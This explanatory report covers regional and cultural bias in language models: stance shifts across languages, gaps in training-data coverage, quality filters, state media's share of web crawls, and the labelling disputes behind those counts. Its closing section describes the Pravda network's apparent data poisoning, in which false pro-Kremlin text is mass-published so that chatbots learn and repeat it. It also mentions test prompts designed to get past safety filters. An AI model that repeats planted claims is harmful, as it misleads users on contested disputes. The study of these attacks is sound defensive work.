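# Reducing Regional and Cultural Bias in Language Models: Training Data, Bias Tests and Contested Disputes

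## What regional and cultural bias is, and where in training it can enter

Regional and cultural bias in language models is a tendency to serve some parts of the world better than others, or to favour one population's point of view. A language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of writing to predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A single conversation rarely reveals the bias, but it shows when someone asks a model the same question in two languages and compares the answers.

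Greece and Türkiye, for example, have a long-standing dispute over islands in the Aegean Sea. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked several models which side is justified and offered the two countries as the possible answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, picked Greece when the question was in Greek and Türkiye when it was in Turkish. Across seven such issues, models reversed their stance between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. The effect would probably look weaker in ordinary use, where a model can lay out both claims instead of having to pick a side. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still give different answers about the war in Ukraine depending on the language of the question.

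Someone who asks in Turkish sees only the Turkish answer, with no sign on the screen that a Greek neighbour got the opposite one. Both may take what they read for an outside opinion. In a 2026 Reuters Institute survey cited by Chupilkin, 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the previous week. Many more people see such answers without looking for them. Furuta's Japanese newsletter article *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of six countries in which 54% had seen an AI-written answer among their search results within a week. Chupilkin leaves it to studies with human users to determine whether these answers change anyone's mind about a dispute.

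### Five things that go by the name of bias

Researchers use the one word for several different faults, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest form of regional bias is missing knowledge of a region. If someone in Nepal asks about Baisakh Purnima, the festival of the Buddha's birth, and why people visit Lumbini for it, a model with this bias might give a vague or wrong answer, though it may answer the same sort of question about Christmas well. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the Baisakh Purnima question from a training dataset written by a multilingual community of volunteers.

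A default country is the country an answer assumes when the question names none. For example, 911 is the right number to call for an ambulance in the United States, but giving that number to someone in Seoul is dangerous. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) asked five models 70 questions about "your country", such as its international dialling code or the first article of its constitution. The models tended to answer for a country that matched the language of the question, though GPT-4 often replied that, as an AI, it had no country.

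Bias can also affect the values behind a model's advice. If a woman asks whether she should turn down a job abroad to stay near her ageing parents, the model may start from her career or from her duty to them. Neither is a factual error, but one may be much closer to what people around her would say. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that models' answers to global survey questions lean towards American and European positions. The values a model expresses can also vary with the language. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) describes an Anthropic study of more than 300,000 conversations with its model Claude, which was warmer in Arabic and franker about shortcomings in Dutch. This difference is not obviously a fault, since an Arabic speaker may want the warmth. But one who would prefer the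 frankness may never learn that the model can provide it.

Stereotyped treatment concerns people more than places. In one test item that Sahu and colleagues reproduce, Tanisha Jackson and Jenny Huynh arrive at a courthouse for a hearing, and the model is asked which of them abstains from drugs. The text doesn't indicate which, so a model that picks one is relying on their names. A model may also assess two job applications with the same content differently because one applicant writes in their home dialect. A model could give accurate, detailed answers about a region's history and cooking and still stereotype the people who live there.

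The last kind of bias is a slant on a contested dispute, meaning a question that states or communities disagree on and that no agreed authority has settled. Some of these disputes are about territory, as in the Aegean, but others are about matters such as who invented the radio. Russians commonly credit Alexander Popov and Italians Guglielmo Marconi. Guey and colleagues found that eleven models named Popov in 85% of answers in Russian and in only about half of the answers in other languages, while Marconi appeared almost everywhere. The slant here is in which inventors are mentioned, and it is mild, since fewer than 5% of all the answers in the study gave a single inventor as settled fact.

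Missing knowledge is easy to score when a question has one agreed answer, as with South Korea's dialling code, which is +82 in every language. Slant is harder to score because there may be no agreed answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a test of factual recall, met this problem when it took its answers from Wikidata, a public database. It lists Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, which Wikidata records under Vietnam although China and the Philippines also claim it. Marking "Philippines" wrong would penalise a model for disagreeing with Wikidata about sovereignty, and one remedy the paper gives is to drop the question. The same list includes Cape Plaka in Crimea, recorded under Ukraine. That dispute is less open, because Crimea is still internationally recognised as part of Ukraine, although Russia has occupied it since 2014. Researchers disagree about which reference standard,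 meaning the answer or spread of answers a test scores against, suits these different disputes.

Consistency across languages does not rule out bias. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. GPT-4o-mini scored full marks in both languages, although its answers on the Aegean flipped. The Chinese model Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both, so it was equally consistent on Taiwan but entirely wrong by the test's standard.

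Researchers often have thousands of answers to score, so they commonly use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Alali and colleagues used one to sort more than 3,000 responses by stance, and 58 of the 60 checked by hand were labelled correctly. Kim and Kim used a model judge for their factual questions but human readers for the disputes, because the judge might introduce its own bias, though they acknowledge that human readers can too.

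### From web page to answer

Developers build a model in stages, and bias against a region can enter at any of them. Most of the training corpus, the body of text the model learns from, comes from a web crawl, in which programs called crawlers follow links and copy the pages they find. If a community publishes little online, or its sites block crawlers, the corpus will contain little of its writing for the model to learn from.

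Websites can block crawlers without anyone deciding that they should. *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era* (Japan Institute of International Affairs, 2026) draws on tests of 52 Japanese government sites. According to Furuta's summary, all of them allowed search engines' crawlers, but five, including the Ministry of Defense's, blocked crawlers that gather text for training. No ministry had announced this as policy, and a security setting may be the whole explanation.

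Next, developers filter the pages to remove duplicates, spam and whatever an automatic check rates as poor writing. If the check was trained on edited English as its example of good writing, it may also remove an active Nigerian forum or a page in dialect.

Developers also weight the languages, deciding how often each one appears in training. Without any adjustment, there would be far more English than text in most other languages. The problem is worst for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Developers can raise such a language's share, but often only by repeating the same few pages, which gives whoever wrote them an outsized influence. If a government or a church wrote most of those pages, most of what the model learns about the place where the language is spoken will come from that institution.

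Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next piece of text in the corpus. This produces a base model, which continues a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Predicting Turkish well means reproducing what Turkish texts usually contain. Alali and colleagues suggest that this explains the Aegean result, because Turkish documents more often support the Turkish position and Greek documents the Greek one, and the language of the question leads the model to draw more on one set or the other. This explanation is plausible, but they did not check it against any model's training corpus.

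Post-training covers the later stages, in which the model learns to behave as an assistant from example answers, ratings and rewards. A narrow group of raters can pass on its own idea of a good answer, and a company can decide how the model handles a sensitive subject. The data also contains less about particular places. Sahu and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere, used a model to tag cultural content in public datasets from different stages. They found it in 65% of a sample of web text for pretraining, 12% of a large set of instructions for post-training, and under 1% of a set for teaching reasoning. Much of the fall comes from the growing share of mathematics and code, which have little room for culture anyway. The later datasets therefore offer fewer chances to learn about a place, but these figures don't measure whether a model forgets what it learned earlier.

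An outsider can seldom tell from the finished model alone which stage of training introduced a bias. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, kept to the Chinese government's position on Tibet and the South China Sea under every form of question that Alali and colleagues tried. A training corpus full of Chinese official text could produce that result, and so could a decision by the developer during post-training. Telling the two apart requires access to the base model, which many companies do not release.

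The prompt, the text a user types in, can also bias a model's answers after training. Kim and Kim distinguish "model bias", which comes from training, from "inference bias", which the language of the question triggers. In their tests, the language of the question had the stronger effect on factual questions, while the model's origin had the stronger effect on disputes. This was especially true of the Korean model, whose answers favoured Korea's side even when the question was in another language. Alali and colleagues found that wording matters too. GPT-5 answered that demands for democracy drove the Arab Spring, but gave the opposite answer when they put a short counterargument before the question.

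Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents, often the web, and give the model what they find before it answers. Any bias in those documents reaches the model too. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that search systems tend to retrieve documents in the language of the question. A Spanish speaker asking about Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast that Morocco claims, may therefore get an answer based largely on Spanish pages.

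The Japanese tests suggest what can happen when one side's pages are missing. Eight of the 52 government sites, including the Foreign Ministry's, blocked access while models were answering, at least through the one company's system that the tests used. When nine models were asked in English whether the Takaichi government's view of history signals a revival of militarism, as China charges, they answered yes 62.2% of the time. Chinese state media, meaning news outlets that the government owns, funds or runs, were among the sources they cited most, and only 2.2% of answers cited a Japanese government site. Blocked access cannot be the only cause, though, because when the question was about visits to the Yasukuni shrine, which honours Japan's war dead, 24.4% of answers cited a Japanese government page and 86.7% still matched China's position.

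### Language, country and culture

Most of these tests vary the language of the question, because that is easy to do, and then draw conclusions about countries or cultures. But people who share a language can live in different countries and have different cultures. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a health question in Spanish, which might come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca in Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. All three can read the same answer, but their clinics, medical norms and beliefs about illness differ. Similarly, an Indian user may ask in English about a flat priced in lakhs (units of 100,000 rupees) and need an answer that fits Indian law, even though the language suggests a user in London or New York.

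Countries are also a poor proxy for culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues that national labels hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences, citing one test that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) adds that cultures change while test questions stay the same. A test may also cover dozens of countries but only a narrow part of life in each, such as the trivia or values questionnaires that *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns about.

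Researchers still rely on these stand-ins. Of the papers surveyed in *CultureMINE* (2026), 72.8% use language as their main proxy for culture and 22.2% use a country or region. Language is a practical proxy because every question is in some language, whereas the model has no information about the user's town, faith or health system unless someone mentions it.

This affects how broadly a result applies. Chupilkin scores each country by averaging the answers in its official languages, so two countries with the same official languages get the same score, even if their people see the war differently. Guey and colleagues assign Nikola Tesla to English because the claim on his behalf is American, although he was born to a Serb family in what is now Croatia. Similarly, a count of the Spanish pages in a training corpus does not show how many came from Mexico, and a developer can add millions of pages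 in English without adding one from India.

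## Measuring which languages, places and cultures the training text covers

Researchers audit a training corpus to find out what it contains. A corpus can hold billions of documents, so they draw a sample and analyze it mostly with software. One program identifies each document's language. A language model then tags the places the document discusses and any cultural content, such as a local festival or a rule of etiquette. People who know the languages tag some of the same documents by hand to check the accuracy of the model's tags. The researchers then use the tags to calculate and compare shares, such as the shares of Spanish-language documents about Spain and about Mexico.

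The tags can miss important information, such as where a writer is from. Suppose a family in Manila posts an account in English of a trip to Kyoto. An audit would count the post under English and Japan but would not record that a Filipino family wrote it.

### Counting languages

Many published figures on languages come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and gives away the collection, which many developers use to build their training corpora. A program called CLD2 assigns each page a main language. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) puts English at 40.58% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.35% for Turkish, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic.

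The shares become tiny further down the list. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' skills in many languages, puts Korean at 0.84%, but Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, at 0.009% and Maltese at 0.003%. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), Urdu, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Swahili each make up less than 0.1% of the crawl, though all have tens of millions of speakers.

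Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, compared each language's share of pages in the crawl data they used with its share of the world's speakers. English had 42.1% of the pages but 18.5% of the speakers. Chinese had 5.6% of the pages and 14.3% of the speakers. Relative to its share of speakers, Arabic had an even larger shortfall, with 0.7% of the pages and 4.1% of the speakers, and Spanish had a smaller one, with 4.4% and 6.8%.

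These figures describe one organisation's crawl, and the web as a whole may look different. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at 20% of web pages and Chinese at 19% as of April 2026. The crawl's shares are probably the better guide to what a model was trained on, since developers train on the crawl. But if the observatory's estimate is roughly right, a developer who wants more Chinese text could find plenty of it outside the crawl. Both sets of figures also ignore page length, so a two-line product page counts as much as a long essay.

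Most of the world's languages do not appear in the crawl's figures, because CLD2 recognises only 160. A page in any other language will count under the wrong language or under none. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of the resources for each language, covers 8,168 languages and gives more than 3,000 of them a score of zero. Only 2,964 have a published grammar.

Programs of this kind also make mistakes with languages they are supposed to know. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), which introduces a test built with speakers of 109 languages, reports that one program labelled an English reference to a Nigerian news article as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. In another case, a French list of ratings for holiday lodgings was labelled Maltese. Such errors hardly affect the figure for English or French, but they can make up much of the count for a language with few pages. If a program mislabelled one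 English page in 10,000 as Maltese, the mistakes would outnumber all the pages now counted as Maltese.

Even a perfect count of languages would be a poor measure of how much text covers some countries. *M-GATE* puts Tagalog at only 0.010% of the crawl and explains that people in the Philippines mostly use English online. A developer who looked only at Tagalog would therefore underestimate how much text there is about the Philippines. With Persian, the risk is overestimating coverage. Mortazavi and colleagues warn against assuming that the Iranian text they reviewed also covers Dari and Tajik, close relatives of Persian in Afghanistan and Tajikistan.

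### Tagging places and culture

A page's web address sometimes shows which country it comes from, but Common Crawl notes that a page with an address ending in .com or .net could come from any country. The alternative is to label the text itself. Sahu and colleagues did this for 5.6 million items from ten public datasets, using Cohere's model Command A.

They adapted their categories from *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, the paper that objects to national labels in tests of culture. "Culture as knowledge" covers facts and traditions, such as which public habits would seem odd in the Netherlands. "Culture as preference" covers attitudes and values, such as one British user's regret about Brexit. "Culture as dynamics" covers how people behave towards each other, such as what gift to bring to a wedding in Egypt. "Culture as bias" covers stereotypes, such as the courthouse question about Tanisha Jackson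 and Jenny Huynh. "General culture" covers looser references, such as an arithmetic problem about the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees. Equations and the request "Tell me about Mount Everest" count as having no culture under this scheme.

The "general culture" category is very broad. The model's instructions treat translating a book passage from Russian to Korean as cultural, whatever the passage is about, and the model tagged 95% of all translation requests as cultural. One request was to translate a line about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese, which would teach a model very little about Brazil.

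The table gives the share of items in each dataset that the model tagged as cultural.

| Type of text | Dataset | Items tagged | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages for pretraining | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Instructions for post-training | Dolci Instruct | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| Preference data (answers rated by an AI) | UltraFeedback | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| Reasoning problems | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% |
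| Instructions written by volunteers | Aya | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| Conversations gathered from a multilingual community | PRISM | 8,010 | 50.3% |
| Conversations submitted by chatbot users | ShareLM | 2.91 million | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues call the decline in cultural content from pretraining to reasoning data a "culture funnel", but the percentages do not fall at every step. They describe the preference data as having even less cultural content than the instruction data. It has fewer cultural items, about 11,000 against 182,000, but they make up a larger share of the data, 18% against 12%. Post-training data also does not have to be low in cultural content. Among the instructions written by the Aya volunteers, 68% are cultural, a slightly higher share than in the web sample.

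The growing share of technical subjects explains only part of the fall in cultural content. Mathematics makes up 42% of the tagged instruction data and 89% of the reasoning data, but almost none of the web sample. The paper's counts imply that if the web sample had the instruction data's mix of subjects, about 35% of it would be cultural instead of 65%. The rest of the fall, from 35% to 12%, happens within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, 88% of the web documents had cultural content, but only 49% of the instructions did.

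Length may explain some of that remaining fall. The researchers tagged the whole text of a web document but only the user's side of a post-training item, because they assumed that a good answer to a cultural request would also be cultural. A 2,000-word web page has far more room to mention a festival than a one-line question does. The 65% also describes their sample, which isn't representative of the corpus. They took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each of the other languages, so Amharic counted as much as German.

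To check the model's tags, three people tagged some of the same items in each of several languages. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On culture, the taggers' alpha ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Their agreement on place was much higher, from 0.71 to 0.94, except in Korean, where it was 0.47. In most cases, the model agreed with the majority of the taggers about as well as the taggers agreed with each other, but on culture in traditional Chinese its alpha was just 0.11.

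Even with this much disagreement, the gap between 65% and 12% is probably real, but the one between 12% and 18% might not be. The check also covered only Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean and Chinese. It included no low-resource languages, in which a model is most likely to misread or miss a custom.

### Which places the cultural text covers

Sahu and colleagues tested how adding languages changes a dataset's cultural coverage. They started with the English part of each dataset and added the other languages one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. The number of places in the cultural text kept rising, but the share of text that was cultural soon levelled off, perhaps because each language brings product listings and software manuals as well as text about its own towns and festivals. Translated text adds no new places, since an American maths problem translated into Swahili still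 contains nothing about Tanzania.

Text in a language spoken in several countries covers those countries unevenly. Among the Spanish-language items in the web sample with both a cultural tag and a place, 32% were about Spain and 13% about Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Another 13% were about Argentina, and about 4% each were about Colombia and Chile. A model trained on this text has more information for answering a question about Christmas customs in Seville than in Oaxaca. Former colonies sometimes get more coverage than the former colonial power. In Portuguese, 74% of the items were about Brazil and 11% about Portugal, and in English, India came second to the United States and ahead of the United Kingdom.

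India was the most common place overall in both the web sample and the instruction data. The sampling may have raised its count in the web sample, since each language in the corpus contributed 10,000 documents and India has many written languages. Most of the other common places in the web sample were in Asia and Europe. Sahu and colleagues found only one country each from Africa, South America and North America among the top 50.

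These counts cover the places people write about, which may not be where the writers live. A Madrid newspaper's report on a Mexican festival counts towards Mexico's share, even if the report gets the festival wrong.

### How quality filters choose pages

CulturaX, like most training corpora, was filtered from a much larger crawl. If a region has little text in the filtered corpus, an audit of that corpus can't show whether people there wrote little or a filter removed much of what they wrote.

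Some filters are simple rules, such as dropping pages that are very short, repeat themselves or contain too many symbols. One widely copied set of rules, from the model Gopher, also checks for common English words such as "the" and "with". Other filters are classifiers, which learn from examples. For *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), researchers trained one on 50,000 documents they considered high-quality and 50,000 random pages from the crawl. Such a classifier scores each new page by how closely it resembles the high-quality examples, and the developer discards pages that score below some threshold. Newer filters use a language model to rate each page. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training corpora, evaluates 16 filters, including some of this kind.

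What counts as quality therefore depends on the examples. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that classifiers remove good writing in dialect. Classifiers can also favour some communities within one country. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research on American school newspapers, which found that the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 was more likely to rate writing from wealthier, better-educated and urban areas as high quality.

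### Whose pages the filters remove

To find out whether filters treat regions differently, researchers need to know where each website's author is, but web pages rarely include that information. Lucy and colleagues got it from the "about me" and "about us" pages of 10.3 million websites with English text. They assigned each site to the country its page mentioned most often, which was right for 91% of a sample they checked by hand. They then ran ten filters on the sites and compared how much each one would remove.

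Several of the filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. The largest difference the paper highlights came from CLD2, which also produces the crawl's language figures. Used as a filter for English, it was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to East Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. The difference was smaller with Gopher's rules, which removed 31% of the East Asian pages and 26% of the Northern European ones.

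Some of this reflects what the sites were for. Nearly 30% of the East Asian sites fell into a group about equipment and product quality, and the filters tend to score such pages low wherever they come from. But when Lucy and colleagues accounted for subject and length, Asia still scored lowest of any continent on every language filter. These filters sometimes misidentified English text as another language when it contained many local names. Other pages really did mix languages, for instance by giving the same text in English and Chinese, and the filter scored each page as a whole. A Taipei hotel that adds a Chinese version for local guests could therefore have its page excluded from an English corpus.

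Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's filter scores and its gross domestic product. Their pages date from 2020 to 2023, and they tested each filter separately, whereas developers usually apply several in a row. Their figures are a reason to test a newer filter for regional differences, but developers can't use them to predict how large those differences will be.

A more recent audit looks at the people a text mentions instead of the people who wrote it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters that remove hateful, sexual or otherwise harmful text. One was a blocklist, which flags any sentence containing a word on a list of mostly sexual vocabulary. It flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while a classifier trained to recognise toxic comments flagged 8.1% of them.

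The researchers calculated the 99.3% only from sentences about Central Americans that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The blocklist flagged almost all of those sentences, but this doesn't mean that developers lose nearly everything written about Central America.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers had picked many sentences that the automatic systems disagreed on, so the figure may be lower for flagged text in general. Still, a blocklist ignores context, so a developer who relies on one will lose some harmless writing.

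Filters in other languages can fail at the more basic task of recognizing good text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes three classifiers trained to pick out high-quality Arabic. Two of them had high accuracy on one test set, yet neither correctly identified a single high-quality text. This can happen when most of the test pages are poor, because a classifier that rejects everything will then be right most of the time. Choosing a filter by accuracy alone could therefore have removed the best Arabic from the crawl. A second test used equal numbers of good and bad texts, but only 52 in total.

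### Closed corpora and inaccurate text

All these audits require access to the text. Many companies do not publish their training corpora, and Lucy and colleagues note that companies often omit details of their filters too. An audit of the crawl shows what a company may have started from. The company may since have bought books, commissioned writing in Hindi or doubled the weight of Korean text, and an outsider would have to look for the effects in the finished model's answers.

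Making a corpus open does not show whether its contents are true. A tourist site that garbles a Nepali funeral custom can get the same tags for language, place and culture as a careful account by someone who grew up with it. If a hundred sites repeat the garbled version, the audit may show better coverage of Nepal even though a model trained on that text would mostly learn the mistake. People who know the custom would have to read the documents to catch this, but the taggers in Sahu and colleagues' check only had to decide what kind of text each document was.

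Counts of language and place also leave out who publishes the text. This matters a good deal in a language such as Uyghur. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in one public corpus to state media.

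## Detecting and removing state-controlled or planted text

The slant of a training corpus can change as developers add new crawls. For example, a government may open a news site in a foreign language, or a newspaper may start blocking crawlers. Common Crawl releases a new crawl roughly every month, so a two-year-old audit may be a poor guide to today's training text.

### Signs of new slant

The simplest check is to match each page's web address against a list of known outlets. If the list labels rt.com as Russian state media, a program can count the pages from that address in each crawl without analyzing their text. This identifies the publisher but doesn't show whether an article is slanted. The sample articles in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* include a Qatari report on an English football cup and a South African one about the singer Davido's new album, both of which count as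 state media. Matching also misses copies of state-media articles on other sites.

A program can find copies by splitting each text into overlapping sequences of a few words and checking how many of them appear in other documents. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde used such a program in building a model for 34 European languages. The program marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had appeared before. Tilde deleted the duplicates to reduce repetition. A developer looking for propaganda would first record which sites carried the copies, because fifty sites that publish the same article on the same day may have one owner.

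Those sites may also share only a subscription to the same news agency. Newspapers around the world print agency reports word for word, so counting copies will raise false alarms. It will also miss translations, since a Polish version of a Russian article shares no five-word sequence with the original. To catch translations, a developer can use embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings, even in different languages.

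A phrase that suddenly spreads can also point to a campaign. Suppose an unusual name for a border region appears on 20 sites in one crawl and on 900 in the next. The developer would check who used the name first and whether the 900 sites are connected. The phrase may have spread for innocent reasons, such as a new treaty that uses it or fact-checkers who quote it in order to rebut a false claim. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes how a false story can fill fringe sites until chatbots that summarise the web repeat it.

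A phrase used to detect state-controlled text has to distinguish one side's writing from the other's. Searching for "Crimea" would find both Russian and Ukrainian pages, but in the articles compared in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Russian state outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The paper also looked for the yes-or-no questions that best distinguish the two countries' articles. A model answered the questions for each English-language article, and at each step a program chose the question that would most reduce its uncertainty about the article's country of origin. For 93.9% of the articles, the chosen questions included whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia.

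Finally, the developer compares the counts with those from earlier crawls. A page that stays online can appear in several crawls, so adding the crawls together exaggerates how much an outlet has published. The same researchers collected 79 million English articles from state media, but these came from only 21 million different web addresses. When they checked 3,000 articles with repeated addresses, 59% were identical and the rest differed only in details such as headers and page layout. The repeats still matter for estimating what a model learns, because developers often train on several crawls without removing duplicate pages.

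### The WorldStateMedia audit

The 79 million English articles are part of WorldStateMedia, a collection of 118 million state-media articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. To build it, the researchers started with State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by their funding, ownership and governance, and editorial control. They used a language model to suggest web addresses for each outlet, checked the suggestions by hand, and kept 1,183. They then extracted every page with a matching address from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public corpora made from Common Crawl. The audit therefore covers text that had already passed the kind of quality filter a developer would use.

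State Media Monitor sorts outlets into seven levels of control, which the researchers reduced to two. "Controlled" covers state-controlled outlets and public and private outlets that a government has captured. "Independent" covers four kinds of outlet that set their own editorial line but differ in whether the state funds or manages them. The Russian broadcaster RT counts as controlled and the BBC as independent.

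In the English crawls, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because there were far fewer pages from independent state media. The paper's figures imply that independent pages fell from about 470,000 in the first crawl to about 20,000 in the last, while controlled pages rose from roughly 300,000 to roughly 350,000. Together, the two kinds of state media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages.

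Suppose a crawl contains 60 independent pages and 40 controlled pages. Most of the independent publishers then block the crawler, so the next crawl contains 3 independent pages and the same 40 controlled ones. The controlled share has risen from 40% to 93%, although nobody has published a new controlled page.

Between two crawls in autumn 2016, the controlled share jumped from 36% to 60% because the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. A jump this abrupt could come from the crawler visiting different sites as well as from governments publishing more. The number of controlled pages later fell, and by 2025 it was well below its 2017 level.

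The controlled share rose from about 70% in late 2023 to about 80% by mid-2024 and 93% by mid-2025. The second increase came mainly from the loss of independent pages, which fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less. The researchers inferred from these counts that independent publishers had opted out of crawling, which a website can do with a public file, robots.txt, that lists which pages crawlers may copy. Publishers may block crawlers because they want payment for their journalism, but a government that wants foreigners to read its views has a reason to let every crawler in. Old copies of the publishers' robots.txt files could confirm that they blocked crawlers.

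The loss of independent pages can affect a model even if the amount of controlled text stays the same. On a border clash, for example, the model may have learned from the same state reports as before but from far fewer public broadcasters that checked them. How much this matters depends on what other news the corpus contains. The audit leaves out private newspapers that no government has captured. The researchers note that state media's share of news pages would be a better measure than its share of all pages, but they did not calculate it.

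State media makes up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. The table gives figures from FineWeb-2, which covers languages other than English up to mid-2024.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of state-media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
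| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share of state media does not necessarily mean government propaganda. In Māori and Norwegian Nynorsk, all the state media text comes from outlets labeled "independent". In Uyghur, 58.5% of it comes from controlled outlets and the other 41.5% from unlabeled outlets, which may not be independent. Controlled outlets supply at least 10% of all Uyghur text, or about 17,000 of 166,000 pages. One new government site with 20,000 pages would more than double the number of controlled pages. The same site would make no visible difference in Chinese, which has 636 million pages in the corpus.

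### Disputes over the labels

Any such count depends on who decides which outlets are controlled. State Media Monitor classified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, as independent until 2025, when it changed the classification to controlled. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America report from 2014 counts as controlled. Under these labels, the collection contains about 9.2 million controlled English pages from the United States, more than the 8.3 million from Russia.

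Using one year's labels throughout ensures that any change in the shares comes from the pages. But the shares also depend on which year's labels are used. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%. The share rises with both sets of labels, but only one set would trigger a developer's alert at 90%.

Reducing seven levels to two also groups very different outlets together. RT, Al Jazeera and Ukraine's news agency Ukrinform all count as controlled, so a developer who removed every controlled page would remove Ukrinform's reports on the war along with RT's.

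Keeping every page from controlled outlets also creates an imbalance, because Russia's outlets publish far more in English than Ukraine's. After removing duplicates, the researchers analysed 215,984 English articles from Russia's controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukraine's. They used a model to extract factual statements, which they grouped into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 topics, including the Libyan civil war and Edward Snowden's asylum, contained statements only from the Russian side. In the articles written in Russian and Ukrainian, the two sides had almost the same number of statements and covered mostly the same topics. The imbalance is therefore in the text for foreign readers, which is what an English-language corpus will contain.

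There is evidence that such text can influence models' answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports an experiment in which retrieving a country's state media moved answers towards that country's territorial claims. It also cites research by Waight and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to China's government.

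### The Pravda network

Unlike RT and Ukrinform, which publish under their own names, the Pravda network consists of hundreds of websites that pass for ordinary news sites. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, describes the network as a group of aggregators that has spread pro-Kremlin content since 2014, targeted more than 80 countries and regions, and relied heavily on machine translation. DFRLab also found links to the sites on Wikipedia. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the network writes nothing of its own and republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources.

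A list of official outlets would miss these sites unless someone added them. A search for near-copies should be more useful, since the sites copy so much, but the developer would also have to look for translations. Bergmanis and colleagues cite an estimate that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

Publishing false text so that models will learn and repeat it is a form of data poisoning. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, accused the Pravda network of attempting this. NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

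Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute this result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, that it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and that it did not separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 English prompts, several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site.

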